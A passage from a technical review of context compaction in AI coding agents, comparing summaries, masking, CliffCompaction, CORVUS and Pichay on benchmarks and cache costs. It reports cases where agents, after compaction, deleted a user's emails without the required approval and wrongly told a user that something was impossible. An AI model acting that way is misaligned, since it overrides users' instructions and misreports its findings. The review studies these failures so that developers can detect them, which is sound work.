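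The trained GLM-4.5-Air also beat a version that Li and colleagues had trained and tested with a 160,000-token window and no compaction, by 66.4% to 64.0%. The model using compaction had an advantage, however, because three compactions let it use up to 320,000 tokens in total. With both models limited to a 160,000-token window and no compaction, the one trained on compaction did worse, at 61.8%. Its training helped mainly when compaction happened. Z.AI nevertheless adopted the method for its larger model GLM-5.2.

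### Training on what the agent does next

A single reward at the end of a task gives little information about any one summary. The agent may fail because a summary left out an important detail or because it made a mistake 50 steps later. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) adds a more direct signal, based on the idea that a good summary should leave the agent's next actions unchanged.

After a compaction, the agent continues with the shortened history. For each token it writes, the training also calculates what the same model would have predicted with the full history. The distortion of a summary *m* is

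*D*(*m*) = Σ KL( *P*(next token | shortened history) ‖ *P*(next token | full history) ),

where the sum runs over the tokens the agent writes until the next compaction or the end of the task. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the model with the full history would run the billing tests with a probability of 90% and re-read a file with a probability of 10%, but with the summary the two are equally likely. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. If the summary had preserved the original probabilities, it would be zero.

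The training rewards summaries that cause less distortion and adjusts later actions towards those the model would have taken with the full history. Both steps use attempts the model has already made, so they need no extra runs.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with a 32,000-token limit. On SWE-bench Verified, the model solved 45.8% of tasks before training, 46.8% after training on the final result alone and 51.1% with the added signal. It also made fewer tool calls, 146 per task against 159. Each half of the signal helped little by itself. The model solved 47.9% of tasks with only the reward for summaries and 47.1% with only the adjustment to later actions. The full signal's 4.3-point gain over training on the final result alone is larger than the variation between the four test runs, but those runs repeated only the test, so another training run might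 have given a different gain.

The method also treats the full history as the standard to match. That is reasonable at 32,000 tokens, and the same model did better still, at 55.5%, when trained with a 128,000-token window and no compaction. But a history full of outdated code and failed attempts may mislead the agent, and a summary that preserved the agent's behaviour would then preserve the resulting mistakes.

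### Training a model to avoid a long history

Sandlund trained an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to avoid filling its context. The model can read a chosen part of a document or start a copy of itself on a smaller task, and each copy has only 8,000 tokens of context. It learned from generated demonstrations of dividing work, for example by having many copies count items in separate parts and adding up the results.

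On OOLONG-synth, which asks questions about totals and patterns across a long document, the trained model scored 0.561 at 80,000 tokens, compared with 0.539 for GPT-5.4 reading the whole document. At 160,000 tokens the trained model scored 0.464 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.556, and at 320,000 the two were nearly level. With only 30 questions at each length, most of these differences are too small to show which model is better. On RULER, GPT-5.4 was ahead at every length except 20,000 tokens, and at 320,000 tokens it scored 0.954 against the trained model's 0.858.

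None of these tasks involved code. Dividing the work can also lose information, much as a summary does. In one RULER task, the model had to find the most common words in a document. Its copies passed on only part of their word counts, and its score fell from 1.00 at 10,000 tokens to 0.18 at 320,000.

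## What a summary loses, and how to check it

A harness has to shorten the history before anyone knows what the next request will be. In the `get_user` example, a summary can safely leave out the names of the failing tests if the developer moves on to documentation, but those names are needed if the developer wants the tests fixed. A better summariser predicts more accurately which details will matter, but it can still leave out one that the next request depends on.

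A harness could avoid guessing what later requests will need by keeping the full history on disk and writing a new summary for each request. *Context Compaction Theory* estimates that, with Claude Fable 5, condensing 800,000 tokens into a 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes each time. Prompt caching would lower the $8 for reading the history but not the $5 for writing the summary. Products therefore summarise once and reuse the summary.

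### The smallest summary that can work

The paper describes compaction as two games. In both, the history is a set of items, such as variable names, error messages and decisions, and a question about them arrives only after the compactor has finished. In the selection game, the compactor keeps some of the items unchanged, up to a size limit. In the generation game, it can write any text within the limit, and a reader answers the question from that text alone. Codex's summaries fit the generation game. Claude Code and OpenCode combine the two, because they can cut old tool output before they summarise.

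The main result links the generation game to one-way communication, a standard problem in theoretical computer science. Alice has some data and can send Bob a single message about it, without knowing what question Bob has to answer. The model that writes a summary is in Alice's position, and the model that continues the session is in Bob's. Any method for one problem also works for the other, with the same message length and the same errors, so the shortest summary that keeps errors below a given rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that does.

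The proof is little more than that observation, but it means existing results about messages also apply to summaries. No model, however capable, can do better than a proven minimum length. An achievable length is less useful to a developer, because a language model may be unable to write or read such a summary. The result also covers only a single compaction.

Writing new text can save a lot of space. Suppose a project has 1,024 files and the agent must know exactly which ones it edited. Identifying one file takes 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a compactor that can only keep file names would need 10,240 bits if the agent edited every file. A written summary can mark each file as edited or not, which takes 1,024 bits in total.

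Other questions can't be answered from a summary much shorter than the original. Suppose an agent lists the packages a project depends on, and the user later asks whether any of them appears on a list of packages with known security holes. That list could name any package, so the summary must contain enough to reconstruct the exact set of dependencies. A phrase such as "standard web libraries" isn't specific enough. Most projects record their dependencies in a file, which the agent can read again.

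### A Bloom filter and a commercial summariser

The paper tests one product on membership questions, such as whether a codebase uses a certain outdated function. A Bloom filter is a well-known compact record for answering such questions. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, a program runs it through several fixed formulas, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets those bits to 1. To look an item up, it computes the same positions. If any of those bits is 0, nobody added the item. If all are 1, the item was probably added, but the filter sometimes reports an item that wasn't, because other items set the same bits. It never misses an item that was added.

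For *N* items and a false-alarm rate of *ε*, a Bloom filter needs about 1.44 × *N* × log₂(1/*ε*) bits. With 15,000 items and a rate of 1%, that is

1.44 × 15,000 × 6.64 ≈ 143,500 bits, or about 18 kilobytes.

The researchers put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens of text, into a conversation and had Anthropic's compaction endpoint shorten it with Claude Opus 4.8. The prompt explained that they would only ask whether particular addresses were on the list. They then asked about 100 addresses from the list and 100 others, and repeated the test three times with different addresses. The table compares the results with those the formula gives for Bloom filters.

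| Record of the 15,000 addresses | Size | Wrong answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full list in the context | 910 KB | 2% |
| Bloom filter with a 1% false-alarm rate | 18 KB | 0.5% |
| Bloom filter as small as the summaries | 1.8 KB | about 32% |
| Opus 4.8's summaries | 1.8 KB | 50.5–55.5% |
| Guessing | – | 50% |

The summaries kept almost no information about which addresses were on the list. Opus 4.8 wrote that it could not store them all and instead described the kinds of addresses, such as phishing pages, sports sites and Canadian topics. Its summary took up about a tenth of the space that a 1% filter needs, so it is fairer to compare it with the small filter, which still did much better.

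The test covers one endpoint and one model, on a task poorly suited to prose. A summariser also couldn't simply write out a Bloom filter, because the 18-kilobyte version would be about 24,000 characters of random-looking text, and nobody knows whether a model could reliably look items up in it. A coding agent can more easily save the exact list to a file and search it with a command.

### One session resumed many times

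Developers complain that a coding agent changed course after a compaction more often than they ask it to recite a list. Woolford and Suzuki (2026) tested this in *Wait...what was I doing?*, using a session in which the agent had changed course.

The agent was the open model Qwen3.8-27B, running in Pi. Another model played the user, who complained that text copied from Pi with the mouse contained unwanted line breaks and spaces. The user asked the agent to find the cause and get one case working as a normal Pi extension. During a long investigation, the agent worked out that an extension could intercept Pi's own copy function and clean the text before it reached the clipboard. It recorded this only in its reasoning. The first compaction happened before it had written any of the extension. Afterwards, the agent built a workaround and wrongly told the user that nothing could intercept the copy.

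Woolford and Suzuki saved the conversation, the project files and the agent's home folder just before that compaction, then repeatedly resumed the session from there. Each run ended when the agent finished its turn or reached a time limit of 90 minutes for runs with compaction and 155 minutes for the slower runs without it. A run counted as keeping the plan if its committed code intercepted Pi's own mouse copy. Woolford and Suzuki registered the hypotheses and analysis in advance. Three separate instances of Claude Opus scored the code without knowing which method had produced it, and they agreed on every run.

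The runs compared three ways of compacting:

- Pi's default is the model-written summary described earlier, which leaves out the agent's reasoning. The agent has no tool for recovering what is missing.
- pi-vcc, a popular extension, makes no model call. It keeps the start of the user's first request and a recent stretch of the session, with each tool call cut to one line. The agent can search older entries, but not its old reasoning.
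- TC, Woolford's own extension, also makes no model call. It keeps every user message and all the agent's visible text word for word, and reduces each tool call to a short label. It also tells the agent what is missing and offers a tool that searches the full record, including the reasoning.

| Model and method | Runs that kept the plan | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen, no compaction | 15 of 15 | 100% |
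| Qwen, TC | 24 of 35 | 69% |
| Qwen, TC without its explanations to the agent | 20 of 35 | 57% |
| Qwen, TC without access to old reasoning | 40 of 70 | 57% |
| Qwen, Pi's default summary | 13 of 35 | 37% |
| Qwen, pi-vcc | 12 of 35 | 34% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, TC without access to old reasoning | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, Pi's default summary | 0 of 20 | 0% |

TC's lead over the other two methods is larger than chance would explain. The drop from 24 to 20 runs without the explanations could be due to chance, but the explanations did change what agents looked for. Of the 37 searches of the old record by agents with the explanations, 8 concerned the design or earlier decisions, compared with none of the 37 by agents without them.

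In most runs that lost the plan, the agent ended up believing that an extension could not intercept the copy. It had raised and resolved this doubt before the compaction. In six of the 15 runs without compaction, the agent raised similar doubts and settled them all in favour of the plan. After a compaction, the agent could arrive at the doubt again from the code, but the record no longer contained the answer.

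Pi's summaries often made this worse by turning an open investigation into a finding. Of the 35 that Qwen wrote, 26 stated flatly that the copy could not be intercepted. Several agents then treated this claim as their own finding, and one wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that there was no way in. Several Qwen runs still overturned a strongly negative summary, so the wording did not clearly decide the outcome. With GPT-6.1 Terra, all 20 summaries presented the investigation as finished, and no run recovered.

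TC did better even when the agent could not access its earlier reasoning. The TC record still contained the agent's remark that it would check how the interface connected to extensions, along with the searches that followed. In 28 of the 70 runs without access to the reasoning, the agent quoted or paraphrased that remark. It kept the plan in 21 of those 28 runs, compared with 19 of the other 42. This comparison was exploratory, and runs in which the agent read the record more carefully may also have been better in other ways.

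Woolford and Suzuki chose this single case because a compaction had already derailed the agent, so it can't show how often that happens in ordinary sessions. The compaction also came at about the worst possible time, because the decision existed only in the reasoning, which Pi's summariser never sees, and nothing was yet on disk. The runs without compaction used a larger window and a slightly different configuration of the model, but TC kept the plan in 7 of 10 runs with that configuration, so the configuration probably does not explain their perfect score. The Terra test has no run with the full history, so nobody knows how often Terra would have followed Qwen's plan anyway.

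Woolford and Suzuki were also testing their own design. The advance registration and blind scoring limit how that could have biased the result, and they published the saved session so others can repeat the test. The 90-minute limit happened to favour TC, but TC still led when they rescored the two runs that had benefited. They note that in an earlier study by Woolford, TC's advantage at retaining facts shrank with a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

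Losing the plan did not always lead to bad work, since a separate command that copies clean text is a reasonable design. The median run without compaction, which kept the full history, read 34.5 million tokens, about twice as many as a run with Pi's summaries.

### Rules and prohibitions

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured what real summaries leave out. They had a model extract 269 requirements that users had stated before a compaction in 44 Claude Code sessions. Another model call checked whether the next summary preserved each requirement and found 19% missing. A second judge, from a different company, found 24.5% missing.

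| Kind of requirement | Example | Missing from the summary |
|---|---|---:|
| Feature to build | Warn the user when a payment fails | 6.2% |
| Way of working | Stop for review after each phase | 35.9% |
| Limit on scope | Leave the audit log alone | 36.8% |

The 269 requirements are spread over seven categories, so the rates for the smaller categories are rough, but a sixfold gap is too wide to be noise. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue working, which doesn't include prohibitions. The judge saw only the summaries, so a rule missing from a summary may still have reached the model through a reloaded instruction file.

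They also ran agents on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program without its source code. Three rules forbid copying the original, using the internet and wrapping the existing program. The summarising prompt included a request for "constraints, or preferences that should persist", but the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth left out 1.93. Repeated summarising explains some of the rise, but part of it probably comes from the mix of models, because the GPT models summarised far more often than Claude Opus 4.6 and account for most of the later summaries. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Opus 4.6 left out 0.51.

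Task scores did not reflect any of this. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether the harness compacted at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens, although GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lower setting and twice at the higher one. The goal never changed and the work was on disk, so the agents could recover what they needed to finish. GPT-5.3-Codex was the exception. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, it scored 0.38 at the lowest setting and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

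A summary that omits a prohibition can do more damage than one that omits a feature. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told. In 100 sessions it deleted nothing before the compaction. Afterwards, in response to a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary had kept the instruction to wait in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%).

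In the same study, researchers planted a rule in 100,000-token conversations, and on average only 17% of the summaries kept it. Results varied widely, with GPT-5.4-mini retaining 98% of the rules in one setting and 6.7% in another. Most of the summarisers were open models. The researchers built many of the conversations by joining shorter ones on similar topics, so the results may differ for a single continuous session. In 126 cases where the rule came from a real bug report and the agent had worked under it throughout, no method retained more than 28.6% of the rules.

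The position and wording of a rule also mattered:

- Rules near the end of the conversation survived more often than rules at the start.
- Marking a rule as an important constraint raised retention with gpt-oss from 9% to 22% under one summarising prompt. Also saying that it applied for the rest of the session raised it only to 24%.
- Repeating a rule helped, but with diminishing returns.
- Rules about how to work survived least, which agrees with the Claude Code sessions.

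### Progress and rejected approaches

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) measured whether an agent could still finish a task after a compaction. Chen and colleagues chose 200 tasks, 96 of them bug fixes, that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped one successful run of each task after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps. One of twelve models then condensed the history to a tenth of its length, and the original agent continued from that summary. On average, it finished 56.7% of all tasks and about 74% of the bug fixes. With summaries from Claude Opus 5, the best summariser, it finished 81.2% of the bug fixes.

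To find out what the summary contributed to the bug fixes, Chen and colleagues also ran the agent with no history and no summary, once with the partly edited project and once with the original files.

| Point of compaction | Original files, no summary | Edited files, no summary | Edited files and summary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% of the steps | 48.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
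| 75% | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

The edited files preserved much of the progress. Early in the task, the summary added no benefit beyond the files. Later it added about 14 points, presumably because by then there were more decisions, rejected alternatives and unfinished steps that the files didn't show.

The conditions were severe. The bug-fix histories averaged only 8,800 tokens, so a summary was limited to a few hundred tokens, far fewer than a product would allow. The agent also got only as many further steps as the original run had needed, so a few repeated searches could make it fail.

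Among the failed runs, which include the web-research and office tasks, the agent was 18 points more likely to repeat work it had already done when the summary left out something important. It was more likely to stop early with a wrong answer when the summary presented a guess as a fact. A guess presented as a fact is harder to notice than an omission, because repeated work shows up in the session while a confident wrong conclusion looks like progress.

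### A convention lost midway

Rajiv Pant, a technology executive, describes a smaller loss in *Context Loss and How to Prevent It*. He was using Claude Code to modernise dozens of files in a Node.js project, and early in the session he and Claude agreed to write all asynchronous code with `async` and `await`. After a compaction, Pant asked Claude to add the convention to the project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, and it did so correctly. But it then converted the last batch of files with chains of `.then()` calls, the older style the convention was meant to replace.

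Pant blames the compaction and suggests that the summary recorded the convention as a finished item rather than a rule for the remaining files. Pant is guessing at the summary's wording, and the agent had just written out the rule, so the rule was in its context when the agent broke it. The compaction may have left the agent unable to connect the rule to the remaining work, or the agent may have made an error unrelated to the compaction. In either case, checking that the rule was still in context would not have caught the mistake, but searching the new code for `.then(` would have found it in seconds.

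### Checks after a compaction

What a developer should check depends on whether the missing information also exists outside the conversation.

| What may be missing | Where else it may exist | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Finished and unfinished work | Project files and version history | Compare the summary with the changed files |
| Behaviour that used to work | Tests | Re-run them |
| Working rules | Instruction file, if someone wrote them there | Search the new code for violations |
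| Limits on scope | Instruction file, if someone wrote them there | Look for off-limits files among the changes |
| Rejected approaches | Rarely anywhere | Ask before the agent plans its next step |
| Conclusions the summary presents as settled | Code or test output that supports them | Ask for the evidence and look at it |

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) proposes testing compaction methods with questions about facts from the history, because a score on the finished task can't show which later question will fail. A developer can do this on a small scale by writing down a few questions and answers before running `/compact`. If the harness compacts without warning, the answers may still be in the session file on disk. The questions should not contain their own answers. For example, "What should happen when a caller leaves out `tenant`?" is better than "Why does `tenant` have no default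 value?", which reveals the decision. The agent should answer without opening files, or the test will measure its ability to search.

If each requirement has a 19% chance of being lost in a summary, five questions about randomly chosen requirements will expose at least one loss 65% of the time (1 − 0.81⁵). If the questions are about scope limits, which each have a 36.8% chance of being lost, that rises to 90%. Losses probably cluster in bad summaries, so the real detection rates will be lower, but scope limits are still the best place to start.

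Recall questions can miss a change of plan. In Woolford and Suzuki's experiment, all three methods removed the sentence that stated the decision, but TC's agents kept the plan far more often. Searching the new context for that sentence would not have revealed the difference. The developer should also ask what the agent will do next and why, then compare the answer with the earlier plan. If the agent calls something impossible, it should point to the code or test that shows this.

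The developer can check the summary's account of progress against the version history, which lists every changed file. In the `get_user` example, the list would include `billing.py`, which the summary called unfinished, and would also show any change to the audit log.

In Ma and colleagues' study, re-running earlier tests and rolling back changes that failed prevented most of the regressions with DeepSeek-V3. Recording the test results just before a compaction helps distinguish old failures from new ones. Tests would probably not have exposed the changed plan in the mouse-copy session, because a workaround can pass every test written for it.

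Claude Code reloads its root instruction file, so the rules in it don't depend on the summary, but someone has to keep the file current. Wang and colleagues automated the idea with a small model that reads each user message, collects any lasting rules and attaches the list to every summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the planted rules. When a model had to choose between an action that followed the rule and one that broke it, it chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time with the list and about 54% without it. Guessing would give 50%.

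Restating a rule in the first message after a compaction is a simpler remedy. In the inbox test, it reduced the sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13 in 100. That isn't enough protection for actions that nobody can undo, so the developer should remove the agent's permission to delete where deletions are permanent.

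## Deleting old material without rewriting it

A harness can also shorten a history by deleting parts of it and leaving the rest unchanged. The agent may then lack something it needs, but it won't mistake a summariser's guess for a fact, as several agents did in the resumed mouse-copy session. It can often recover the deleted text by rereading a file or rerunning a test.

### Masking on a small example

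Masking replaces old tool output with a short placeholder and leaves the model's reasoning and tool calls in place. For example, while an agent adds `tenant` to the callers of `get_user`, the harness might keep the two newest outputs in full and mask the older ones.

| Tool output, oldest first | Tokens | Before the sixth model call | Before the seventh |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Search results for `get_user` | 600 | Placeholder | Placeholder |
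| Contents of `users.py` | 5,000 | Placeholder | Placeholder |
| Test log | 3,000 | Placeholder | Placeholder |
| Contents of `billing.py` | 4,000 | Full text | Placeholder |
| Contents of `reports.py` | 2,500 | Full text | Full text |
| Confirmation of an edit to `reports.py` | 100 | – | Full text |

If each placeholder takes 20 tokens, masking cuts the tool output from 15,100 tokens to 6,560 before the sixth call, and from 15,200 to 2,680 before the seventh.

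The agent now needs `billing.py`, but masking has just removed its contents from the window, so it has to make an extra model call to read the 4,000 tokens again. It has also lost the names of the failing tests, unless it mentioned them in its own text. Masking keeps that text and the tool calls, so the history still grows, but more slowly.

### Masking compared with summaries

*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko et al., 2025) compared masking with model-written summaries on the 500 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each run used the research harness SWE-agent and could last up to 250 steps, where a step is one model call and its tool output. Masking kept the ten newest outputs. Once 31 steps had accumulated, the summary method summarised the oldest 21 and kept the last ten.

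| Model | Solved: full history | Masking | Summaries | Cost per task: full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% | $1.12 | $0.55 | $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% | $0.51 | $0.46 | $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% | $1.29 | $0.61 | $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% | $0.41 | $0.18 | $0.24 |
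| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% | $0.56 | $0.24 | $0.25 |

Masking cut the cost by more than half in every setup except Qwen3-32B with reasoning, whose median run had only 15 steps. It was also cheaper than summarizing in every setup except Qwen3-32B without reasoning.

Most of the differences in solve rate could be due to chance. With reasoning on, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 4 points with masking and 9 with summaries, both statistically significant. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that neither method significantly reduces performance, which is true of the other four set-ups but not this one. In later tests by Fan and colleagues, agents also solved similar numbers of tasks with masking and with summaries.

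Summaries cost more than masking, partly because they made runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning averaged 52 steps with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that a summary obscures signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop, but they did not test this directly. The model calls that wrote the summaries made up at most 7.2% of the cost of a task.

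The number of outputs to keep depends on the harness. On 50 tasks in another harness, OpenHands, masking did much worse than summaries with a window of ten, but matched them with a window of 58. This is probably because OpenHands keeps failed edits and retries in the history, while SWE-agent removes some of them, so ten steps cover less useful work in OpenHands.

### When a later edit needs the deleted text

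Zou, Wang and Hao (2026) found in *Compress What You See, Not What You Say* that masking did more damage to two small coding agents. They ran 499 of the same bug fixes in OpenHands, with masking that kept the three newest outputs in full. SWE-Master-4B-RL, a model with extra training on software tasks, solved 27.5% with the full history and 17.6% with masking. Qwen3-4B, the model it was built from, fell from 14.5% to 12.2%. Masking halved the size of each Qwen3-4B request, but the model needed 61 calls per task instead of 38, so the total text it read fell by only a quarter.

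Coding agents often edit a file by giving the exact text to replace, followed by the new text. If the old text is off by one character, the edit fails. An agent that remembers the purpose of a function but not its wording has to read the file again.

Zou and colleagues tested how much keeping exact text helps, using their own method, which compresses old outputs into a numerical form instead of deleting them. SWE-Master solved 51 tasks when all outputs were compressed, 88 when the newest one stayed as text, 111 with the newest three as text, 115 with eight and 128 with all of them. These results come from single runs and don't show how many outputs to keep when masking, but they suggest that the last few matter most.

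### How deletion breaks the prompt cache

When a harness masks one more output after every step, each change to the history prevents the provider from using its prompt cache for anything after that output.

Suppose *W* tokens follow the newly masked output, and masking has removed *D* tokens so far. Without masking, the provider would read all *W* + *D* tokens from the cache at price *r*. With masking, it processes *W* tokens at the cache-write price *w*. Masking therefore lowers the input cost of a call only if

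*D* > *W* × (*w*/*r* − 1).

Ten steps at roughly 1,700 tokens each, the size measured in the TraceLab logs, give a *W* of 17,000 tokens. At Opus 5's prices, a cache write costs 12.5 times as much as a cache read, so masking saves money only after it has removed about 195,000 tokens. Where cached text costs a fifth of the normal input price, the threshold is 68,000 tokens.

Zou and colleagues estimate that masking in SWE-Master cut the text read per task from 4.40 million tokens to 1.64 million but raised computation by about 8%, probably because the moving window kept invalidating the cache. In *CliffCompaction*, Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a sliding window, which drops the oldest steps entirely. On SWE-bench Verified, it cost 9% more than keeping everything with Kimi K2.7 and 7% more with GLM 5.2. Lindenbauer and colleagues calculated their reported savings for Qwen3-32B using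 prices with no cache discount, so the savings would probably be smaller with a provider that offers one.

### One large cut at a time

A harness can avoid most of this cost by deleting a lot at once and then leaving the history alone. CliffCompaction does this without a summarising model:

1. The history grows unchanged until it reaches a limit, such as 32,000 tokens.
2. The system prompt, the user's first message and the most recent steps stay in full.
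3. In older steps, the harness cuts the model's reasoning to 300 characters and each tool call to about 150, which usually preserves the command or file path. It keeps tool outputs of up to 500 characters and deletes longer ones.
4. It deletes everything that remained from the previous compaction.

Because of the last rule, the method never shortens text that it has already shortened. The drawback is that old steps disappear completely after two compactions unless the agent mentions them again.

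The table shows results for Kimi K2.6 on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. With its full 256,000-token window and no compaction, the model solved 59.2% at $0.40 per task.

| Context limit in tokens | CliffCompaction: solved | Cost per task | Summaries: solved | Cost per task |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 32,000 | 61.4% | $0.24 | 58.4% | $0.24 |
| 16,000 | 61.4% | $0.19 | 55.5% | $0.26 |
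| 8,000 | 50.0% | $0.25 | 43.0% | $0.60 |

With a 16,000-token limit, CliffCompaction halved the cost. Its gain of about two points over the full history amounts to two tasks, which is within the variation between runs. Its six-point lead over summaries at the same limit is more convincing. Nguyen and colleagues also compared CliffCompaction with Claude Code's own compaction, running GLM 5.3 Flash in Claude Code on a newer version of the benchmark. Both methods kept the context to about 45,000 tokens. CliffCompaction solved 76.7% of the tasks, and Claude Code's compaction solved 71.0%.

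The saving is smaller than 50% for some kinds of work. On SWE-bench Verified, in a simple harness with short runs, a 16,000-token limit cut Kimi K2.6's cost only from $0.19 to $0.17 and lowered its solve rate from 73.9% to 71.9%.

In the longest test, Kimi K2.7 had up to 400 steps to speed up GPU programs, with a 128,000-token limit. With CliffCompaction, the programs ran 3.58 times as fast as a standard baseline, at $8.32 per problem. With summaries they ran 3.47 times as fast, at $8.10, and with the sliding window 2.86 times as fast, at $21.52. Adding masking to the summaries raised the cost to $12.84, even though the harness waited until it could remove 20,000 tokens at once. The results for CliffCompaction and summaries are too close to show which is better. The agent could also time every attempt and keep its best program on disk, so it had little need to remember old attempts.

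Agents went back to the source more often when old material was deleted. Compared with keeping the full history, they re-read files on SWE-bench Verified about five more times per task with CliffCompaction and 2.4 more times with summaries. Nguyen and colleagues argue that agents accept a plausible summary but return to the file when they notice an obvious gap. The extra reading costs money but may prevent the kind of false certainty that derailed the mouse-copy session.

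The published algorithm keeps the user's first message but has no rule for keeping later ones. These benchmarks don't test for this weakness because each task has only one user message. In the `get_user` example, the developer objected to a default value for `tenant` in a later message, so the algorithm would delete the objection once it was no longer recent.

### One current copy of each file

Much of what a harness could delete is outdated or repeated file text. Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found in *CORVUS* that 834 of 3,207 file reads by Claude Sonnet 4 (26%) were of files the agent had already read. Each repeat read added another copy to the history. After an edit, the older copies were outdated, and an agent that tried to replace text from one of them would get an error.

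CORVUS keeps these copies out of the history by recording only a file's path when the agent asks for the file. Before every model call, the harness reads all recorded files from disk and puts their current contents at the end of the context. In the `get_user` example, the old definition would disappear as soon as the agent edited `users.py`. Old search results and test logs would still show it, because CORVUS replaces only file reads.

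Zheng and colleagues tested four models on 573 tasks. Sonnet 4.5 improved most. On 382 of the tasks, which cover four programming languages, it needed 28 model calls instead of 45 and half as many input tokens. Its pass rate over all 573 tasks went from 28.1% to 29.5%, and no model's pass rate changed by more than 1.4 points. Combining CORVUS with masking saved more tokens than using either alone. In that test, Sonnet 4.5 read an average of 1.45 million tokens per task with neither method, 1.12 million with masking, 0.80 million with CORVUS and 0.65 million with both.

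The reported cost fell from $5.27 to $2.62 per task, but these figures are a poor guide to a real bill because they are token counts multiplied by Sonnet 4.5's full prices, with no discount for cached text. With a cache, the ordinary growing history is cheap to re-read, but the file block moves further along with every call, so the provider has to process it again. At Opus 5's prices, processing 20,000 tokens of files again costs as much as re-reading 200,000 tokens from the cache.

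Moving the files to the start of the context would keep them in the cache until one changed, but any edit would then force the provider to reprocess the whole history. On 50 tasks, agents also needed more calls with the files near the start, averaging 35.5 compared with 29.8 when the files were at the end.

### Fetching deleted text again

Operating systems move data out of main memory when space runs short and load it back when a program needs it. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (Mason, 2026) applies the same idea to the context window. The paper first measures 857 Claude Code sessions by one heavy user over about four months. Of these, 59 were conversations with the user and 567 were subagents. In the median conversation, the model processed each byte of tool output an average of 84 times.

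Mason's program, Pichay, sits between Claude Code and the model provider. It replaces any tool output larger than 500 bytes with a placeholder once the output is more than four user messages old. For a file, the placeholder gives the path and size and adds "Re-read the file if you need its content." If the agent re-reads a file that hasn't changed, Pichay keeps it in the context until someone edits it.

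The main evidence that deleting old material is safe is a replay of 29 recorded sessions, but the rate it reports is almost meaningless. The agent asked for removed text in 354 of 1,393,000 cases, or 0.0254%. That total implies about 48,000 removals per session, so the replay must have counted the same outputs again on successive requests to the model. The agent also still had the text in the original sessions, so it had little reason to ask for it.

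In live use, the agent needed removed text again much more often. In one ordinary coding session, Pichay removed the contents of four files, and the agent needed one of them again. In a session of 681 turns across several projects, Pichay made 680 removals and the agent asked for removed text 659 times. The agent was switching between more files than Pichay would keep, and the session ended when the agent reached the provider's rate limit.

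Mason also had Claude Sonnet 4 continue 18 saved sessions, with and without their old tool output. Model judges slightly preferred the replies from the shortened histories, by 37% to 28%, with the rest tied. In two sessions, however, the shortened history led to an empty reply because the user's next message referred to something that was only in the deleted output.

Mason argues that a harness should remove any text the agent won't need for more than one call, since keeping it costs money on every call and fetching it again costs money once. This argument leaves out the cache discount. At Opus 5's prices, keeping a 5,000-token file costs $0.0025 per call. Fetching it again late in a session costs about $0.03 to store the file plus $0.05 for an extra call with 100,000 tokens of history. So removing a file the agent will need again saves money only if at least 33 calls pass before the agent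 fetches it.

Deleting old material temporarily raises costs because the provider has to reprocess text it would otherwise read from the cache. When Pichay replaced 12 turns with one sentence, the share of the context read from the cache fell from 100% to 25% for one turn, and the provider reprocessed about 105,000 tokens. Mason recommends saving up such changes and making them together.

### Removing the model's own replies

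Masking and CORVUS keep everything the model wrote, including its mistakes. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing the model's earlier replies. Using 350 real chats of 5 to 10 exchanges each, they had four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answer the users' later messages from full and shortened histories. GPT-5 judged which answer was better.

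| What the model received with the current message | Models with quality comparable to the full history |
|---|---:|
| The user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 |
| Only the latest exchange | 3 of 4 |
| The user's messages, without the replies | 1 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 |

"Comparable" is a generous standard here, since the two confidence intervals can be up to 10 points apart. The shortened histories did well partly because 36.4% of the later messages were largely self-contained, such as new questions on another subject.

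Old replies sometimes made later ones worse. In one chat, the user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked for t-SNE, another such method, instead. With the earlier code in its context, the model copied a UMAP setting into the t-SNE code and introduced a bug. Without the earlier code in its context, the model wrote correct t-SNE code. Huang and colleagues found such carry-over in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies, including 30 cases of incorrect code.

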